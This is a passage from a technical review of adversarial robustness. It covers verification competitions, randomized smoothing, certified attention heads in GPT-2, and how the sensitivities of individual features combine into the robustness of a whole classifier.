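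An annual competition compares such tools on equal-cost hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organizers published the final test problems, which makes the results more trustworthy than a developer's own comparison. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next competition for July 24–25, 2026, in Lisbon. The tools read networks and properties in standard formats, so a researcher could submit a network cut at a feature without writing a new verifier. However, Ren and colleagues and Maleki and colleagues both still test on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are far smaller problems than the language models in which researchers now study individual latents.

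### Exact certificates for linear features

For a feature that is linear in the input, the attack value and the certified bound are equal. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, study classifiers that project an image x onto a few components, Wx, and then take a weighted sum, u·Wx. This sum is a linear feature with weights Wᵀu, so its sensitivity is exactly ε times the dual norm of Wᵀu.

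They compare ordinary principal components with sparse ones, which use only some of the pixels, and argue that sparsity makes features more robust by shrinking the dual norm. This is true for a single component under an ℓ∞ adversary. A component of length 1 that spreads its weight equally over 784 pixels has a dual norm of 28, while one that spreads it equally over 49 has a dual norm of 7.

Under an ℓ2 adversary, the argument doesn't work for single components. Steunou and colleagues give every component length 1, so the dual norm is 1 with or without sparsity. Dividing by the standard deviation can favor the ordinary components, because the first of them has the largest variance of any unit direction. Steunou and colleagues find that accuracy falls more gradually under strong attacks with sparse components than with ordinary ones, but those experiments place a small nonlinear network after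 the projection, so the exact certificates don't apply to them.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any size, but it certifies a different feature, f̂, in place of f. The value f̂(x) is the average of f over many copies of x with added random noise. Salman and colleagues mention the method as a way to certify classifiers with high probability, outside the family of relaxations they studied. It also works for a real-valued feature if its range is known.

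Suppose f always lies between 0 and 1, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every input coordinate. An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can then change f̂ by at most

ε / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4·ε/σ.

The slope of f̂ in any direction equals the average of f times the noise component in that direction, divided by σ². This is largest when f is 1 wherever the noise points in that direction and 0 elsewhere, which gives a maximum slope of 1/(σ√(2π)). A ReLU feature has no upper limit, so one would have to clip it before applying this bound.

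The bound applies only to f̂ and does not limit how much the original feature f can change. Suppose f is 0 until one input coordinate reaches 0.05 and then jumps to 1. At an input where that coordinate is 0, a perturbation of 0.1 can change f by 1. With σ = 0.5, the same perturbation can change f̂ by at most 0.08. The classifier uses f rather than f̂, so its behavior depends on the jump.

The bound is also useless for ranking features, because it is the same for every feature with the same range. A sharper version uses p = f̂(x). After the perturbation, f̂ is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a feature with p = 0.5 can rise by at most 0.079 and a feature with p = 0.01 by at most 0.007. But a feature that is constant at 0.5 gets the same limit of 0.079 as one that jumps from 0 to 1 at x. Also, p must be estimated by sampling.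 With 10,000 noisy copies, the estimate is within 0.02 of the true average with 99.9% confidence.

### Certified attention patterns in GPT-2

The closest result to a certificate for a component of a pretrained language model is for attention heads. An attention head gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that the token with the largest weight stays the same under every change of up to ε in each coordinate of the vectors that represent the tokens. Values of ε from 0.001 to 0.002 correspond to 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest actual change of token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even a single word.

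The method represents the set of reachable activations by polynomials instead of boxes, so it can follow correlations through the products that determine attention. It also uses the constraint that the attention weights add up to 1. In one of the paper's examples, three weights have ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the constraint, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so the first token might not outweigh the second.

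Wang and colleagues had earlier identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, that detect repeated names: heads 0.1 and 0.10 (heads 1 and 10 of the first layer). Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, they could certify head 0.10 on all 60 sentences but head 0.1 on only one. At ε = 0.001, they could certify head 0.10 on 57 sentences and head 0.1 on none, and at ε = 0.002 they could not certify either head on any sentence.

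Ordinary inspection reveals part of this gap, although they describe it as invisible. Head 0.1 showed the expected attention pattern on only 36 of the 60 unperturbed sentences, while head 0.10 showed it on all 60. But this difference doesn't explain the whole gap, because head 0.6 showed the pattern on even fewer sentences, 31, and they could still certify it on 47%. A failed certificate might also reflect a loose bound rather than a fragile head. That is probably not the main reason in this layer, because the method certified 70.2% of cases at ε = 0.001, while sampling and PGD together found no counterexample in 72.7%.

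### A stable head that does little

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also used their certificates to decide which of two heads to remove from a 1,218-parameter transformer that detects repetition. Removing either head left the model's ordinary accuracy at 100%. The gradient with respect to the input was about 50,000 times as large for head 1 as for head 0, so a rule that removes the head with the smaller gradient would remove head 0.

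At ε = 0.02, they could certify head 1's attention in 97% of cases and head 0's in 72%. They still removed head 1, because a head has to respond to its input to find a repeated token, and they took head 1's greater stability as a sign that it was doing little. With only head 0, the model kept 100% accuracy under attack at all three budgets they tried, while with only head 1, accuracy fell to 90% at the two larger ones.

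Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% with Zhang, Huang and colleagues' rule and 78.5% with the gradient rule. The two rules led to different choices in eight runs. The researchers call this a minimal proof of concept and leave open whether it would work in a real language model. The result is a useful warning against treating low sensitivity as a virtue, since a feature that ignores its input has zero sensitivity and is easy to certify.

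### Where the guarantee becomes an estimate

The certificates weaken after the first layer.

| Model and layer | ε | Polynomial method | Intervals | CROWN | Not refuted by sampling and PGD | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 72.7% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 2,700 |

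If the certificates are valid, the true share of stable cases for GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) is between 41.1% and 90.9%. Intervals do better than CROWN in all three rows, so the reversal for feature B in the small network was not an isolated case. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute CROWN's poor second-layer results to the step that converts attention scores into weights.

The polynomial method reaches the second layer by approximating everything below it with a linear function around the original input and adding a remainder for the error. A proof would need the largest possible error, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate it by taking the largest value from 30 sampled perturbations and adding safety margins. This has the same weakness as the CLEVER score, because the largest value in a sample can be below the true maximum.

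They argue that their results are still sound because a provable limit on the remainder exists and is always larger than the estimate. That doesn't follow, since a number below a valid upper bound need not itself be an upper bound. Using the provable limit would solve the problem but make the results much less precise. On a small synthetic transformer, the limit was at least 75 times the estimate. They also report that attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, which is reassuring, but certificates are supposed to replace that kind of evidence. The results for heads 0.1 and 0.10 don't have this problem because the first layer needs no remainder.

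Even a fully proven result of this kind doesn't bound a feature's value. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tokens contribute +1 and −1 to some feature, so the head contributes 0.8. If a perturbation changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the first token still has the largest weight, but the head's contribution falls to 0.2. The polynomial sets also enclose the activations, so one could use them to calculate bounds on a feature. In the second layer and beyond, those bounds would also depend on the sampled remainder.

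## What a feature's score says about the whole classifier

Knowing the exact sensitivity of every feature is not enough to determine how robust the classifier is. A two-label classifier computes a score F = b + w₁·f₁ + … + wₙ·fₙ, and the adversary has to attack all the features with a single perturbation. The perturbation that moves one feature furthest may hardly move another, or may move it in a direction that pushes F toward the correct label.

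### Limits on a weighted sum

Let Sᵢ be the sensitivity of feature i at some input. No perturbation can change the term wᵢ·fᵢ by more than |wᵢ|·Sᵢ, so the sensitivity of F is at most

|w₁|·S₁ + … + |wₙ|·Sₙ.

F reaches this limit only if one perturbation pushes every feature to its extreme, in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. There is also a lower limit, because the worst perturbation for feature 1 changes F by at least |w₁|·S₁ minus the sum of the other terms. For example, the sensitivity of F lies between 3 and 7 if the terms are 5, 1 and 1, and between 0 and 2 if there are only two terms, both equal to 1. The lower limit is zero unless one feature's term is larger than the sum of all the others, which is unlikely in a layer of several hundred units.

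If the weights are positive and the labels equally common, the average of y·F under attack is at least the weighted sum of the features' robust usefulness. A sum of robustly useful features is therefore robustly useful. This lower bound doesn't show that the sum is robustly useful if some of the features are non-robust.

### Two fragile features with a robust sum

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, u and x, where u is 0.6 times the label and x is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.8. The adversary can change x by up to 1 but cannot change u. The classifier adds two features, f₁ = u + x and f₂ = u − x, each of which has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

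| | f₁ | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ = 2u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average product with the label | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average product under attack | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

Both features are useful and non-robust, yet their sum has the correct sign on every input, whatever the adversary does. For an input with label +1, the adversary has to lower x to reduce f₁ and raise x to reduce f₂, so it can't reduce both at once. Adding the two worst-case values gives −0.8, but the true value of the sum is 1.2.

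The cancellation depends on the weights. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1, the score becomes 2u + x, which the adversary can change by 1.

### Many stable features with a fragile sum

A classifier can also be fragile when each of its features is robust. Suppose a classifier adds 100 features with variance 1, and the adversary can move each of them by only 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation. If one perturbation lowers them all by that amount, the sum falls by 10, and an input with a score of 4 ends up at −6.

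The sensitivity of the features' sum depends on the directions of their gradients. For 100 linear features with gradients of length 0.1 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, every feature has a sensitivity of 0.1, but the sensitivity of the sum varies widely.

| Gradients | Sensitivity of the sum |
|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 10 |
| All perpendicular, as in the example of Goh's ensemble | 1 |
| Fifty pairs in opposite directions | 0 |

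The norm also matters. If each feature depends only on its own pixel, the gradients are perpendicular, but an ℓ∞ adversary can change all 100 pixels at once and move the sum by 10.

Scores that use the label capture some of this. If each of the 100 features has usefulness 0.05, its robust usefulness is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, and the negative value indicates a problem that the sensitivity of 0.1 alone does not. If each has usefulness 0.15, all of them are robustly useful, and the average of y·F under attack is at least 15 − 10 = 5. This bounds only the average, and the input with a score of 4 still changes sign.

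Trained networks contain features that probably change together. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) counted channels whose activations on an image were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. They found more of these channels in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. Scoring such channels separately would count the same weakness once for every copy.

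### Class selectivity and consistent movement

Leavitt and Morcos offer an explanation of adversarial vulnerability that resembles accumulation. They measure a unit's class selectivity as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ₂ is its average on all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. By adding a term to the training loss, they produced networks with higher or lower selectivity.

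Higher selectivity made the networks more robust to FGSM and PGD but less robust to natural corruptions such as blur. For a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, strongly reducing selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%. Training on PGD examples increased selectivity. One reservation is that PGD's steps were only 0.0001, so on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 it would need about 630 steps to use the full budget of 16/255. Leavitt and Morcos checked for gradient masking and concluded that it doesn't fully explain the result.

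Leavitt and Morcos suggest that units in low-selectivity networks respond more consistently to perturbations, which an adversary can exploit. They found that the lengths of the units' gradients varied less between images and between units in these networks. But the lengths alone don't determine whether the units' effects add up or cancel. In the example with 100 linear features, all the gradients have the same length, and the sum can still move by 10, 1 or 0. Leavitt and Morcos also found that the Jacobian of the network's output, which does reflect how the units combine, was smaller in high-selectivity networks. This is better evidence that those classifiers are more stable, but it doesn't show whether the reason is shorter gradients or better cancellation.

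### Scoring a neuron by its effect on the output

Suri and Evans score a penultimate neuron by Δ, the distance its output must move to change the prediction. This score depends on the classifier's weights, but it covers only one neuron at a time. If a perturbation moves neuron i by dᵢ, it closes a fraction dᵢ/Δᵢ of the gap between the two class scores. The prediction changes when the sum of these fractions exceeds 1. With 100 neurons that each have Δ = 10, moving one of them by 0.1 closes 1% of the gap, and moving each of them by 0.1 in its harmful direction closes it completely.

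To test the score, Suri and Evans designed attacks that each target a single neuron. They calculated the output the network would give if that neuron moved by Δ, then searched for an image perturbation that produced this output. They repeated the attack separately for each of several neurons with the lowest Δ, and counted a success if any attempt worked. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

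| Training | Ordinary PGD | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial (ℓ∞) | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| With a penalty on sensitive neurons | 49.5% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 66.9% |

Suri and Evans find it surprising that targeting a handful of neurons works so well. Changes in the other neurons may explain most of this success, because the search optimizes for a match with the network's whole output and does not require the chosen neuron to move. Attacks aimed at the neurons with almost no variance, which are unlikely ever to move by Δ, still caused misclassifications.

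The last row also contradicts their conclusion that the penalty made the network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than adversarial training did. That is true under PGD, which fooled the penalized network on 49.5% of images and the adversarially trained network on 50.7%. However, the 16-neuron attack fooled the penalized network on 66.9% of images, so PGD had overestimated its robustness.

### Removing the features that score worst

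Removing a fragile feature can make a classifier more fragile. In the cancellation example, deleting f₁ from f₁ + f₂ leaves only f₂, and the average product under attack falls from 1.2 to −0.4. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (2019) argues that pruning a feature reduces its vulnerability to zero and therefore reduces the network's. Deleting f₁ does cut the average sensitivity of the two features from 1 to 0.5, but it also makes an invulnerable classifier vulnerable.

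Experiments have given mixed results. In *DeepCloak*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with FGSM, added up how far each of its 256 penultimate units moved, and zeroed the units that moved most. Removing 1% of the units raised accuracy under attack from 29.6% to 39.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 94.3% to 93.7%. The effect was much smaller in a second network, where removing 10% of the units raised accuracy under attack from 23.6% to 26.3%.

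These gains may not hold against an attack adapted to the modified model. Gao and colleagues say they generated adversarial images and tested them on each model, but do not mention recomputing the attack after removing units. If they reused the images, the perturbations partly targeted units that had been removed. An adversary who knew about the removal could target the remaining units. FGSM is also a weak attack. The ranking uses raw changes in activation, so it depends on the scale of each unit.

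Suri and Evans hoped that pruning neurons would improve robustness while preserving accuracy, but found no amount of pruning that did. Removing the 20% of neurons with the lowest Δ reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the highest Δ, made almost no difference. They think this contradicts the account of robust and useful features given by Ilyas and colleagues, but the two papers use different measures. Neurons with a low Δ strongly influence the output, whether or not the adversary can move them easily, so removing them should reduce accuracy.

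The small transformer that Zhang, Huang and colleagues pruned is another warning, since it was more robust without its more stable attention head. Some recent defences rescale activations instead of removing features. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, train a module to do this, with one sign of the scaling amplifying the effect of an attack and the other reducing it. They report consistent gains in robustness across several networks and datasets. Because the module learns from its effect on predictions, the gains don't show that features with high individual scores caused the vulnerability.

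A convincing test would rank features by a direct search on each one, remove the most sensitive, and run a new attack on the reduced network. It would also need to compare that network with others that had lost the same number of randomly chosen features.

### Whether a robust classifier has robust units

Researchers also infer that features are robust because the classifier is. Springer and colleagues call the penultimate units of an adversarially trained network robust "by definition", and Ilyas and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they use such a network to build a dataset of robust features. However, adversarial training penalizes errors in the network's output, so it favors robust combinations of units. The individual units can still be fragile, as f₁ and f₂ are even though f₁ + f₂ is robust.

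In *Robust Feature Leakage*, another comment on Ilyas and colleagues, Goh (2019) separates the two meanings by proposing two definitions of a robust feature for more than two classes. The first requires the feature itself to be robustly useful for at least one class, and the second requires it to come from a model whose predictions stay the same under small perturbations for at least 80% of test images. The linear features in Goh's experiment satisfy both definitions, but a unit in a deep network could satisfy the second without the first.

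Carletti and colleagues tested what happens when a robust network's features are combined differently. They froze all but the last layer of adversarially trained networks and retrained that layer on clean images. The CIFAR-10 attacks in the table use the same ℓ2 budget as the original training.

| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, retrained | Accuracy under attack, original | Accuracy under attack, retrained |
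|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 88.8% | 68.3% | 67.2% |
| 1 | 80.1% | 82.5% | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 67.7% | 22.9% | 8.7% |

With a budget of 3, a classifier retrained on the same units is more accurate on clean images but much less robust. Carletti and colleagues conclude that the latent space is "not inherently robust". With a budget of 0.5, retraining made little difference, which agrees with an earlier study they cite that examined only one model. The loss of robustness was smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy under attack fell from 38.9% to 34.5% for a 50-layer network trained with a budget of 3.

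These results show that a classifier built on a robust network's features is not always robust. They don't prove that individual units are fragile, because the new layer could also have combined many stable units whose small changes add up.

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks are highly vulnerable to perturbation, even though the networks are robust at the input. This leaves open whether any allowed change to the image can produce the changes in activations that those layers are vulnerable to.

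### Images rebuilt from a robust classifier

The assumption about robust units matters most in Springer and colleagues' main experiment. They wanted to know whether non-robust features respond to fragments of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, or to unrelated statistical quirks of the dataset. The experiment has three steps.

1. Train a classifier on perturbed images with random labels, as in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. It should learn only non-robust features.
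2. For each test image, start from a different, randomly chosen image and change it until its penultimate activations in an adversarially trained network are close to those of the test image. Keep the test image's label. Springer and colleagues argue that only robust features can predict the labels of these rebuilt images.
3. Test the classifier from step 1 on the rebuilt images.

The classifier correctly classified 46.8% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. On four sets of images rebuilt from networks with different degrees of adversarial training, its accuracy was between 21.4% and 23.4%, while chance accuracy is 10%. Springer and colleagues conclude that the classifier's non-robust features are entangled with robust ones.

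Part of this result may come from robust features that step 1 did not remove. A small perturbation towards a random label can make even a robust feature agree slightly with that label. Goh trained a linear classifier on provably robust features of such a dataset, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly.

Springer and colleagues controlled for this by training a second classifier on consistently wrong labels, so that any robust features would point to the wrong class. It scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, barely above the 10% expected by chance. On ImageNet-9, a nine-class set of photographs, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, compared with 11.1% by chance. The ImageNet-9 result is much stronger evidence that the classifiers have something in common.

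It is less certain whether the shared information is robust. In the cancellation example, the units u + x and u − x together determine u and x. An image rebuilt to match both units therefore also reproduces x, even though the original classifier ignores x. If x helps predict the label, another network can use it on the rebuilt images.

This could happen even if every unit were robust. If the units were u + 0.01x and u − 0.01x, the adversary could hardly move either of them, but 50 times their difference is exactly x. The claim that the images contain only robust features therefore needs the stronger assumption that no combination of the units carries useful, fragile information. For their version of the procedure, Ilyas and colleagues state the further assumption that rebuilding an image does not affect features outside the representation.

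Other conclusions don't depend on either assumption. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary training on rebuilt images produces a classifier with some robustness. They measured this directly, so it holds whatever the individual units do. Springer and colleagues found that a standard network recognized 79.9% of images rebuilt from a slightly robust network but only 58.3% of those rebuilt from another standard network. They also found that adversarial examples made on slightly robust networks were better at fooling other networks. Both findings concern whole representations or classifiers, so the assumption is needed only to describe the shared features as robust.

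### Adversarial examples without useful features

Feature scores may also miss attacks that do not exploit any feature of the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. A new network trained on these examples cannot learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist alongside those that use non-robust features.

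Crawford and colleagues measure how common the two kinds are. For each attacked network, they train four others in the same way from different random seeds. They measure how much the four networks' average output differs between the original image and the adversarial one, then divide this by the typical difference between two clean images of the classes involved. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changed features that all the networks use. A score near 0 means that it exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

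The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

In standard networks, most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, while nearly all successful attacks at 8/255 change shared features. A shared feature's robust usefulness score would therefore provide little information about attacks at the smallest budget.

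The method sorts adversarial examples, not neurons, into two kinds. Both kinds have to change the penultimate activations, so a neuron's sensitivity doesn't reveal which kind it contributes to. A low score could also mean that the perturbation changed a genuine feature that only the attacked network had learned. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and that the method may fail when separately trained networks behave very differently.

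In one experiment, a classifier became more robust while its features did not. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly, raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. It also reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changed shared features stayed at 0.013 on average, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

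Crawford and colleagues also examined a network trained on images rebuilt from a robust classifier. Its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on it scored below 0.10, so most changed features that similarly trained networks shared. They conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged, because a dataset cannot determine how a new network processes its images. The result is also consistent with the rebuilt images having contained fragile information from the start, as they would in the cancellation example.
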